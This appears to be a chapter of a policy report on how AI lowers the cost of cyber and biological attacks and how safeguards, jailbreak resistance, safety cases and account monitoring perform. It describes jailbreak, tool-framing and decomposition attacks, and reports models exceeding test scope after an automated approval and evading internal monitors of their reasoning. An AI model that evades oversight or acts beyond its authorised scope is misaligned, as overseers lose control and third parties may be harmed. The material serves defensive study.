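### Where AI cuts the cost of an attack

A bottleneck can limit how often an attacker tries as well as whether an attempt succeeds. A skilled team may be able to carry out an attack but lack the resources for many. In the Google DeepMind study *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues argue that the main danger from advanced AI in this field is that it sharply reduces the time, money or expertise needed for stages that used to require a lot of it. They distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated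 attacks, from throughput uplift, which increases the speed and scale of attacks.

Their method has four stages:

1. They choose a set of typical attacks, drawing on more than 12,000 cases in which people tried to use AI in cyberattacks.
2. They identify the expensive phases of each attack.
3. They test whether a model can make those phases cheaper, for example by doing the work faster or more reliably.
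4. They combine the results into a score for how much the model could reduce attack costs.

To find the expensive phases, the researchers asked ten offensive security experts at Google about 13 major attacks since 2010. The experts estimated how many working days and how much other spending each phase would take if a median-skilled Google cyber expert repeated the attack without AI. The researchers converted the days into money at $500,000 a year and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

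| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious tools) | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |

The costs of the phases add up, unlike their probabilities of success, which multiply. For an attack with these average cost shares, making weaponization free would cut the total cost by about 36%, while making installation free would cut it by only 3%. Making both weaponization and reconnaissance free would still leave about 45% of the cost. AI would have to reduce costs in at least five of the seven phases to make the attack ten times cheaper.

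Even a partial saving can produce throughput uplift. Suppose a team has $1 million a year, spends $100,000 on each attack and succeeds half the time. It can make ten attempts a year and expect five successes. If AI cuts the cost of each attack to $64,000, the team can make 15 attempts and expect seven or eight successes, even though its members are no more skilled.

The cost shares are a poor guide to what would stop a novice, because a phase that takes a Google expert an afternoon may be cheap in the survey but impossible for a beginner. The 13 attacks were also unusually damaging, and a single attack can skew an average. Actions on objectives cost an average of $525,000 with the SolarWinds espionage campaign included and $16,500 without it.

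AI may not help most in the expensive phases of an attack. The models by Murray and colleagues suggest that AI gives the most uplift in gaining initial access, running malicious code on the victim's systems and causing the final damage. Reconnaissance is not among these, although it was the second most expensive phase in Google DeepMind's survey. The two studies divide attacks differently, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why knowing which tasks AI does well isn't enough to predict which attacks will become cheaper.

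The kind of task that AI is weakest at can also change from one model to another. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 40% of the tasks on operational security, including avoiding detection, but only about 6% of those on exploiting software weaknesses. They concluded that the AI of early 2025 mainly increased attackers' speed and scale. In Irregular's later tests, GPT-6 Astra did better on exploitation than on operational security. The tests differed, so only the order of the scores can be compared, not their size. This suggests that defenders who relied on AI being bad at exploitation in 2025 can no longer do so.

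### From test results to the risk of bioterrorism

Biological attacks are too rare to provide a reliable success rate. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates what a given test result would mean for the risk of an attack. It covers one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people makes a known virus and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It does not cover state programmes or larger terrorist groups.

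The model multiplies six factors:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with the relevant education and enough money. L is the share of them who could make the virus in a laboratory, and O is the share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside the lab, such as getting materials and avoiding the police. R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

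Righetti then supposes that an AI system passes two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to complete a demanding virology procedure within three months. In the second, AI helps graduates write attack plans that judges score at 7 out of 9 on the scale from RAND's planning exercise. Hong and colleagues found no such laboratory gain from mid-2025 models, although their trial used different tasks.

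The table gives the central assumptions, with arrows for the values that change when AI passes both tests and nobody adds safeguards.

| Assumption | Biologists with laboratory PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Success outside the laboratory (O) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
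| Would try each year, per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

For all three groups, E is 20% and D is 2.5 million. One of the report's summaries labels O as the share "caught or stopped", but the calculation uses it as a success rate.

With AI, the number of people who could carry out the whole process rises from 89,000 to 981,000, an elevenfold increase. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These are averages over rare epidemics with very high death tolls, so most years would have no deaths.

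Righetti assumes that O stays the same in a scenario where AI gives good operational advice, because two effects cancel out. Someone who succeeds in the laboratory without AI is probably unusually capable or persistent, and so more likely to succeed outside it too. When AI helps less capable people through the laboratory stage, the average ability of those who reach the next stage falls. The operational advice offsets the resulting drop in the success rate.

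Righetti also assumes that AI would double the share of people without a laboratory PhD who would try, reasoning that better odds attract more attempts. Multiplying the central values gives an annual risk of 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with it. If that share stayed the same, the risk with AI would be about 0.7%. Nearly half of the estimated increase therefore comes from assuming that more people would try, and the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence about laboratory skills.

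Attackers may also fail because they give up. Righetti estimates that of the people willing to spend one month on an attack, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. Yet forecasts by biosecurity experts imply that, without AI, 63% of the successes among science and engineering graduates would come from people who keep going for at least a year. To raise the overall success rate by much, AI would have to shorten the work enough that people who now give up after three to six months could finish it, not just make the most determined people a little faster.

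The report also varies the factors separately and together. If the laboratory success rate among these graduates rises to 10% and nothing else changes, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If instead the share who try rises to one in a million, the figure stays below 33,000. If both rise, it exceeds 100,000.

Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate was an increase in annual risk from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to the report's figures. This agreement is only limited support for the figures because the reviewers had already seen them in a draft. The report's 90% range for annual risk with AI, from 0.15% to about 13%, is also far wider than the difference between the two sets of estimates. Laboratory trials could narrow the range for L, but they can't measure how many more people would attempt mass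 murder if it became easier. Righetti suggests that government agencies with private information may be better able to reduce that uncertainty.

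## How much jailbreak robustness each kind calls for

One successful jailbreak is enough for an attacker who needs a single answer. An attacker who needs help every day for two months has to get past the safeguards repeatedly, and each attempt gives the provider another chance to notice. How strong the safeguards must be depends on how many successful interactions the attack takes, whether the attacker can keep and copy the output, and whether the provider can still step in afterwards.

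| Kind | Successful interactions needed | What the attacker can keep | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A few | The answer, permanently | Ban the account, but not take back the answer |
| Planning | Dozens, often over weeks | The latest version of the plan | Cut off further revisions |
| Execution | Hundreds or thousands of actions, often within hours | Stolen data, access and tools | Stop the run, though harm may come first |

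Once a fact leaks, the attacker can save it, post it or sell it. An attacker who is banned can also keep a saved plan, but it loses value without revisions. An agent that depends on the provider's model stops when the provider cuts it off. If the provider cut off the agent on Marlow Freight's network at noon, the attacker would still have any file it had copied out that morning.

### The interaction-count model

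Suppose that each interaction carries a chance q that the provider detects the misuse and bans the account before the attacker gets anything useful. An interaction is one question and answer with a chatbot, or one action by an agent. If detections are independent, an attacker completes n interactions with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ

To hold that probability to 10%, the provider needs

q = 1 − 0.1^(1/n)

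| Kind | Illustrative number of interactions (n) | Detection rate needed per interaction (q) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 3 | 54% |
| Planning | 60 | 3.8% |
| Execution | 1,000 | 0.23% |

A monitor that catches only 4% of individual planning requests would still stop about nine in ten attackers seeking help with planning, whereas one that catches half of all harmful questions would let one attacker in eight get all three answers. Refusals alone don't count towards q, because an attacker can rephrase a refused request and try again.

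On these figures, knowledge uplift calls for the strongest protection per interaction and execution uplift for the weakest. But the model assumes one account, independent detections and instant bans, and all three assumptions may be false for real attackers.

### Extra accounts, shared weaknesses and slow reviewers

An attacker with ten fresh accounts, each with a 10% chance of completing the task, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. This assumes the attacker starts from nothing after each ban, so the true chance is probably higher. Answers and plans carry over to the next account, and access to a victim's network may too, since agents can build on earlier progress.

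If an attacker loses only the interrupted interaction with each ban, a planner facing a q of 3.8% would need two or three extra accounts on average and would almost certainly finish with ten. The provider would need a q of about 20% to hold that planner's chance of finishing with ten accounts to 10%. The equivalent q is about 90% for an attacker asking three questions and 1.4% for one taking 1,000 actions. Making new accounts hard to open can therefore matter as much as improving the monitor.

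Detections are also correlated. Suppose half of all planners use a jailbreak the monitor never detects, and the other half use one it detects in 7.6% of interactions. The average q is still 3.8%, but about 50% of planners complete their 60 interactions instead of 10%. A universal jailbreak has this effect because one success makes the next ones likely.

A gap in coverage can disable detection for a whole group of interactions at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such gap that lasted eleven months. Links between interactions can also help the provider, because 60 mildly suspicious requests from one account may look much worse together than separately.

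The last problem is delay. If a ban takes effect only after d further interactions, the last d interactions are effectively unprotected, and the chance of finishing becomes

(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵈ

An agent that acts every ten seconds takes about 2.8 hours to perform 1,000 actions. If reviewers need half that time to respond to an alert, the agent's chance of finishing rises from 10% to 32%. If they need three hours, the agent always finishes. A person who asks one planning question a day gets only one extra answer if review takes a day, so human review can work reasonably well against planning. Against a few quick questions or a fast agent, the provider needs automatic systems that block the output or action before it takes effect.

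### The 2025 misuse safety case

The interaction-count model leaves out how much effort attackers are willing to make. Clymer and colleagues account for this by measuring protection as an amount of time. Their safety case concerns a hypothetical developer whose AI model, without safeguards, could give novices meaningful help along one pathway to large-scale harm. The developer can't argue that the AI model is too weak to be dangerous, so it must show that its safeguards keep the expected harm below a stated threshold.

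The developer begins by measuring how hard the safeguards are to evade. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the pathway, and a red team (people the developer pays to defeat its safeguards) tries to get useful answers from the model. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). This produces a curve for each team member that shows how many requests the model had fulfilled for them after a given amount of time.

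The test is meant to be easier for the red team than a real attack would be for a novice. The red team's members are more skilled than most novices and can start with the easiest requests. They can also buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a real attacker might. They earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the developer, so they don't profit from a reassuring result.

Constant bans would slow the testing, so the developer leaves the red team's accounts open and adds a time penalty whenever it would have banned one. A second red team estimates how long each ban would delay an attacker by trying to get around the identity checks.

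The developer then uses these times in an uplift model. If an attacker makes Q requests a day and spends E(r) days evading safeguards to fulfil r requests, the chances of success with and without safeguards are related by

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

For example, suppose an attacker needs 30 days to make 30 requests and another 30 days to get them past the safeguards. The chance of success after 60 days with the guarded model is then the same as after 30 days with the unguarded one. An attacker who would give up after 45 days never reaches that chance of success.

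To estimate risk from this, the developer needs to know how long attackers keep trying. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 attempts, using invented figures and assuming that safeguards double the time needed.

| Attacker gives up after | Attempts | Success without the assistant | Success with it unguarded | Success with it guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 500 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 300 | 1% | 10% | 3% |
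| 6 months | 200 | 4% | 30% | 10% |
| Expected successes | 1,000 | 11 | 95 | 29 |

The unguarded assistant adds 84 successes per 1,000 attempts, and the guarded one adds 18. Suppose attackers make one attempt every two years and each success causes $10 billion of damage. The added risk is then $420 million a year without safeguards and $90 million with them. If the developer's threshold were $100 million a year, it could release the guarded assistant but not the unguarded one.

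Clymer and colleagues also require the developer to keep testing after release, because a much larger group of people can then search for jailbreaks and share them. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues checked this limit by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. They call the one-month limit arbitrary and say it would be too long for an attack that takes only a few days.

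The method makes a developer's assumptions visible, but they can still be unreliable because experts have to estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much damage they would do. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They also consider a safety case hard to justify where a few requests could cause significant harm, so the method suits planning uplift better than uplift from a single dangerous fact.

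### Changing the safety case for execution

The safety case assumes that an assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. That is reasonable for a novice who has to read each answer and act on it. It is less reasonable for an agent, which can run overnight while the attacker does something else. To cover agents, the uplift model would need to count money, computing power and accounts as well as the attacker's hours.

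The time spent evading safeguards also has to be divided by the number of attacks it makes possible. If an attacker takes 50 hours to find a jailbreak and then uses it against 100 networks, that is half an hour per network, while an attacker with one project would spend all 50 hours for that project alone. The safety case assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, but an attacker with a working agent can add targets with little extra effort. The developer would have to estimate how many attacks each jailbreak makes possible before somebody fixes it.

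The red team's task would also change, from collecting answers to trying to get the agent to complete attacks on a test network. The developer would record how far each run got before the safeguards stopped it. A run stopped after the agent has copied sensitive files is still a partial success for the attacker, so the risk estimate needs a figure for the harm at each stage. The time allowed for a response would have to shrink from a month to minutes or less. Clymer and colleagues leave attacks this fast as an open problem.

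Automation may also make jailbreaks easier to find. In October 2026, Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with human entries to its bug bounties, which reward people for reporting weaknesses. The tests covered eight questions and three generations of the company's biological weapons classifiers. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months. An outsider may have fewer resources and may be banned before making as many attempts. Even so, a safety case based only on human effort could overestimate how long safeguards will last.

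### Why ASL-3 targets long workflows

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections meant to stop people with a basic scientific or technical education from getting significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first activated them in May 2025, for its Claude Opus 4 model. The company had not established that the model needed them, but could no longer rule it out. At launch, the real-time classifiers covered only biological weapons.

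Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company aimed its ASL-3 protections at "extended, end-to-end CBRN workflows". Biosecurity specialists told Anthropic that weapons development demands a lot of knowledge and skill, is prone to failure and is often held up by one or more bottlenecks. They thought that AI would contribute mainly by helping repeatedly over a long period. Anthropic therefore did not design ASL-3 to withhold single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent, though its safeguards often block questions about them anyway.

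Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. Anthropic is most worried about jailbreaks that would work on most questions in a domain and leave the quality of the answers largely intact. A jailbreak that lacks either property would be of limited use over a long project.

Anthropic's public test of an earlier system, which guarded against chemical weapons questions, shows that getting one answer is a poor predictor of getting a whole series. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four managed all eight, and those four needed about 50 hours on average. Some of the others may have lost interest, so the result doesn't prove that they would have failed with more time.

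Anthropic also expected to fix jailbreaks as they appeared. It predicted that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The gaps would disrupt a project that needed steady advice, but someone with three questions could wait until a jailbreak was available and ask them all at once.

By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since the launch, which was better than it had predicted. However, fixing the jailbreaks that researchers reported privately had taken longer than Anthropic hoped.

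### Objections to the focus on universal jailbreaks

One objection is that an attacker could get a detailed plan from the model in a single session and carry it out over several months without asking for anything else. Anthropic is less confident in its protections against this, but considers it less likely than prolonged use.

Anthropic's own planning trial gives some support to both sides. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic, those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. Brief access can produce a much better plan on paper. But every participant's plan contained critical failures, so an attacker would probably have needed to revise it. These results come from a 2025 model, and Anthropic did not repeat the trial with Claude Opus 4.6. A newer model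 might leave fewer mistakes to correct.

Critics also argue that a determined attacker can develop a jailbreak for the topic that matters, without needing a public or universal one. Some think about ten hours of work would be enough. Even Anthropic's average of 50 hours is only about a tenth of a twelve-week full-time project (480 hours). If attackers have to spend that time only once, it won't deter many of them.

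Attackers need new jailbreaks more often when the provider fixes them quickly. If each jailbreak takes 50 hours to find and lasts two weeks, a twelve-week project needs six of them, which adds 300 hours of work. If each lasts six weeks, the project needs two, which adds 100 hours. The delays that Anthropic reported in fixing jailbreaks therefore weaken its protection against planning uplift in particular.

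The provider also has to learn that a jailbreak exists. Anthropic pays for reports and searches black markets, but an attacker who keeps a method private may avoid both. Offline monitoring, which checks conversations after they happen, could reveal private jailbreaks in use, but by February 2026 the company had given it less priority because the results had not been useful enough to act on. However, an attacker who develops a jailbreak alone has to make many failed attempts, any of which could draw attention. A novice also may not recognise when the jailbroken model gives a plausible but wrong answer.

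A third difficulty is that some single answers are extremely valuable. This is clearest in computer security, where one unknown weakness in widely used software could expose many organisations. Anthropic allows for this in a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which it published in July 2026. The scale has four parts:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
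- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can find or obtain it.

A broader jailbreak scores higher, partly because it is more likely to cover every step of a long attack. But Anthropic can raise the final rating if one output is severe enough, even when the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable. Counting interactions is therefore a poor way to decide how strongly to guard against rare answers that could do great harm on their own.

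### The limit set by open-weight models

A provider's safeguards don't bind someone who runs an open-weight model on private hardware, because that person can remove any monitor and retrain the model to stop refusing. In the interaction-count model, q is zero, so safeguards don't limit how many interactions the attacker can complete. What the attacker can achieve still depends on the AI model's ability and on the parts of the attack that AI can't perform.

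Open-weight models also limit how much a closed model's safeguards can achieve. If an equally capable open-weight model will appear in three months, an attacker has little reason to spend four months evading safeguards. This caps the useful delay that E(r) can represent in the safety case. Waiting also takes less effort than finding jailbreaks, so some attackers may choose it even when it takes longer.

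Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models took about three months on average to match the best closed models on its general capabilities index. That estimate is a year old and doesn't show how far open-weight models lag in biology or computer intrusion.

On a given task, there may be no lag. After someone reported a way past the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic tested whether other models could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a software weakness. All of them could, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For that demonstration, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. We can infer little from this comparison about harder tasks that only the strongest closed models can do.

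A jailbreak's rating can therefore fall without any change to the jailbreak. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software weakness that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it at the time would have given attackers a real advantage. Today it would give them none, because Log4Shell is well known and ordinary scanning tools detect it.

When a capable open-weight model appears, attackers are more likely to succeed without a closed assistant, so the measured uplift from the closed assistant falls. Its developer could then correctly report in a safety case that the product adds little risk, even though the total risk has risen.

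Protection against open-weight models has to come from outside the model. In their calculation, Clymer and colleagues treat such measures as reducing either the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage it does. Patching software vulnerabilities and screening DNA orders both have this effect.

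## How current safeguards perform against questions, plans and actions

When an attacker uses a hosted model, the provider can check a single request, the account's history, the agent's actions or the user's identity. Each check reveals a different part of an attack, so a model's safeguards can work well against one kind of uplift and poorly against another.

### Where each safeguard acts

| Safeguard | What it examines | Uplift it sees best | What it can miss |
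|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal and classifiers | One request and its answer | Knowledge | Requests that do harm only in combination |
| Monitoring across conversations | What an account has asked over days or weeks | Planning | Work spread over several accounts or providers |
| Monitoring and permissions on tool use | The agent's actions | Execution | Code that the attacker runs elsewhere |
| Identity checks | Who holds the account | None directly | Stolen accounts and verified users who lie about their purpose |

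Suppose an intruder sends a model the same requests as Marlow Freight's junior tester. A classifier that reads one request at a time can't distinguish the two users. One that reads the whole history may not be able to either, because the intruder can claim to have a contract. To tell them apart, the provider has to check each user's identity and whether Marlow hired them.

Permissions limit what an agent may do, for example by requiring approval before it connects to a new server. They protect honest users from an agent that does more than they wanted, but an attacker who builds the scaffold can approve every request. Approval can also fail when nobody is paying attention. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes an AISI simulation in which GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber classifiers switched off, often asked for permission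 before attacking software outside the scope of its test. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and the model sometimes treated that as approval.

When a user is malicious, the provider itself has to monitor the agent's actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company monitors all tool use by customers' Astra agents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that classifiers check the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions and can stop a task automatically. OpenAI built this system mainly to catch agents that exceed their authority, and has separate safeguards against misuse. The written reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence. Astra puts less incriminating information in it than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to sabotage a task. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports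 that the next version evades such monitoring better in some tests.

### Refusals in chat and refusals by agents

Tests in 2024 suggested that refusals learned in conversation carry over poorly to agents. AgentHarm, a benchmark from that year, tests whether models with tools will carry out malicious tasks. Early studies of browser agents found that models that refused harmful requests in chat often attempted them when controlling a browser.

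*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* compares how often models refuse harmful requests made directly and the same requests framed as operations for software tools, using 1,040 matched pairs of prompts covering 13 kinds of harm. The tool version lowered the refusal rate from 85.2% to 45.0% for GPT-OSS-20b, from 76.9% to 46.3% for DeepSeek-Chat, and from 80.7% to 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the three models, GPT-OSS-20b refused direct requests most often and the tool version least often, so a developer can't infer a model's refusal rate for tool operations from its rate for direct requests.

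Refusals were even rarer in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026), which gave eight models 20 hacking challenges aimed at American infrastructure, with five attempts at each. Six of the models refused at most 5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash never refused. Only 18 of the 800 runs showed the behaviour the researchers wanted. In the other study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused about 70% of the tool requests. The results probably differ because hacking commands look the same in an authorised test and in a crime, while many other harmful requests reveal their purpose.

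Part of the gap in refusal rates between chat and agents may come from how researchers count refusals. A chatbot without tools may answer a request to send threatening emails by saying it can't send email. If a grader counts this as a refusal, giving the model an email tool will lower its refusal rate even if it cites harm as a reason to refuse just as often as before. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore separates refusals that mention harm from those that mention only missing tools.

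The way a test counts refusals can also make an agent look safer than it is. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reproduces the instructions for AgentHarm's automated judge, which reads each message the agent writes. If the judge classes any message as a refusal, the whole run counts as refused. An agent that copies a company's files and then declines to publish them could get the same score as one that declines at the start. A test of execution uplift should also record what the agent did before it stopped.

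More recent evaluations look at agents' actions. OpenAI grades both the actions and the final response, using difficult examples from real use. It reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at recognising and avoiding harmful actions. OpenAI ran this test on its own models, and the result doesn't show whether Astra still refuses less as an agent than in chat.

### Willingness and competence

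An agent that agrees to a harmful task may still fail at it. If the agent attempts every task that it doesn't refuse, the share it completes is

harm rate = (1 − refusal rate) × success rate when it tries

Suppose a weak agent refuses 20% of harmful tasks and succeeds at 10% of the rest, so it completes 8% of all the tasks. A strong agent that refuses 80% and succeeds at 90% of the rest completes 18%, more than twice as many, despite refusing four times as often. To match the weak agent's 8%, it would have to refuse about 91% of the tasks. A developer therefore has to raise refusal rates as its models improve to keep the danger constant.

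*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* found that most of the models it tested were very proficient at the challenges in simple conditions. Nova 2 Lite and Nemotron Super 120B were not, which the researchers attributed to weak general agent skills rather than a lack of hacking knowledge.

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares scientific agents with the models they run on, using 50 harmful requests, each repeated three times. Several of the largest increases in harmful answers came with lower refusal rates. According to the study, however, a low refusal rate shows only that an agent openly rejects few requests, not that it gives a correspondingly large number of successful harmful answers.

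### When every part looks harmless

Decomposition is the main obstacle to detecting a harmful plan, because each separate question can be ordinary. Marlow's tester asks how long a network survey takes, which systems drivers depend on, and how to reach one server from another. An administrator might ask any of these questions in normal work, so a provider that refused them all would block many administrators as well as the intruder.

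In January 2025 a man set off a vehicle bomb outside a hotel in Las Vegas, leaving one person dead and seven injured. He had used ChatGPT, but his reported questions were ordinary ones, about matters such as ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (first published as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) use this case to argue that tests with openly harmful requests miss an important form of misuse. They introduced Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), a way of generating test questions for decomposition attacks. A stateful defence remembers a user's earlier requests.

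The researchers wanted questions that only a strong model could answer and that a well-protected model would refuse. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept those that met three conditions:

- several strong models with fewer restrictions agreed on the answer;
- Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused to answer;
- weaker models got the answer wrong in at least four of five attempts.

Fifty multiple-choice biology questions remained, along with some on cybersecurity. The researchers then tried to get the biology answers from models with safeguards by asking directly, by using known jailbreaks, and by splitting each question into parts. When they split a question, a weak model without safeguards combined the partial answers.

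| Protected model | Correct when asked directly | Best result with a jailbreak | Best result with decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Decomposition beat the best jailbreak by the widest margin on GPT-5, the model that resisted jailbreaks best. GPT-5 answered about 48% of the separate parts but only about 1% of the whole questions. Training a model to resist jailbreaks evidently doesn't teach it to recognise a harmful project from one of its pieces. However, splitting up a question made the result worse when the model would answer the whole question.

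The researchers deliberately chose questions that weak models fail, so the 50% figure doesn't estimate uplift across all malicious tasks. They also counted an answer as correct if strong models agreed on it. Multiple-choice questions test knowledge, even when the attacker gets the answer in pieces. The results show that decomposition can defeat checks on single requests, but not how well it works for a plan that an attacker revises over several weeks.

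*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, tested how models respond to hacking procedures requested step by step. A script kiddie is an unskilled attacker who relies on other people's tools. The researchers designed eight hacking tasks that such a person might attempt, split each into harmless-looking steps, and had experts check that the steps were feasible. The ten models they tested, all from mid-2025, rarely refused individual steps, although they recognised safety concerns in a separate evaluation. Most of the models produced working code.

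In the same study, 38 novices also made 101 attempts at the tasks, using either model-written code or the internet alone. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps on seven of the eight tasks. A second analysis, which combined separate estimates of the code's effect on each task, was less conclusive. The estimated chance that a randomly chosen participant with the code would beat one without it was 59%, with an interval of 46% to 72%, which includes an even chance. The code probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

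Weaker participants seemed to gain the most. Among people who worked under both conditions, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the best performers. Some of this improvement may be regression to the mean, since people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time.

An attacker who runs the code on their own computer also avoids any monitoring of the provider's tools. The provider sees a series of programming questions but not the attack itself.

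### Monitoring the account

Brown and colleagues also tested whether a provider could detect decomposition. They measured each detector by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A standard filter scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the separate parts of harmful questions. Training it on examples of these exact attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76. Unlike a jailbreak, which still contains the harmful question in some form, a part may contain nothing harmful.

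The researchers then tested a stateful defence, which judges the user instead of the prompt. It stores each user's most suspicious requests and has a language model read them together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger of two models, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller one, so recognising a pattern seems to require a capable monitor. Brown and colleagues found that attackers could still weaken the defence by mixing in many harmless requests. The method also relies on the provider being able to link all of a person's requests, so monitoring for plans depends on identity checks.

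Even a good monitor raises many false alarms, because attackers are rare. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 users are planning an attack, and that a monitor flags 80% of attackers and 1% of everyone else. It will flag 8 attackers and about 1,000 innocent users. If the provider bans every flagged user, more than 99% of the bans will be mistakes. If staff review each case first, they will read about 125 histories for every attacker they find.

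A provider can respond to weak evidence with something milder than a ban. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests, and monitoring considers more context. OpenAI also says its safeguards now make better use of information from several conversations. Checking across conversations is the right kind of safeguard against planning uplift, but *Path to Astra* doesn't say how often it detects an attacker.

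Tests of agents are beginning to cover whole plans as well. *Helpful to a Fault* observes that most agent-misuse benchmarks use a single instruction. Its framework draws up an illicit plan for a user who appears harmless, adapts follow-up requests to the agent's responses, and records which phases the agent completes. This tests a safeguard against planning better than counting individual refusals does.

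### What a 91.5% refusal rate measures

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but the comparison may overstate it if the prompts resemble a fixed set described in the system card. Attacker models wrote that set specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI expected those earlier models to do worse on it. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise one attacker's style, OpenAI took half of the set's prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

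The system card's jailbreak tests also leave out the classifiers that protect the product, so they measure only one layer of protection. In that respect, they make the product look easier to misuse than it is.

A refusal rate is a poor guide to how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, the attacker would have a 59% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 93% chance in 30. But the same refusal rate could mean that 8.5% of the prompts always work and the others never do. Repeating a failed prompt would then never work, while anyone who found or bought a working one could use it until OpenAI fixed the weakness. Banning accounts after a few suspicious attempts would help in the first case, and fixing jailbreaks quickly would help more in the second.

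Another test in the system card is closer to this problem. Attackers can change their approach over several turns, and the model passes only if it withholds harmful help on every attempt, so the test gets harder as the number of attempts grows. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models against attackers quite different from those in its training.

OpenAI said that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models. This figure doesn't show how much got through, or how many of the blocked users were doing legitimate work.

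A newer model can be easier to jailbreak than an older one. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the two GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, and OpenAI adjusted what they refuse.

### What independent testers found

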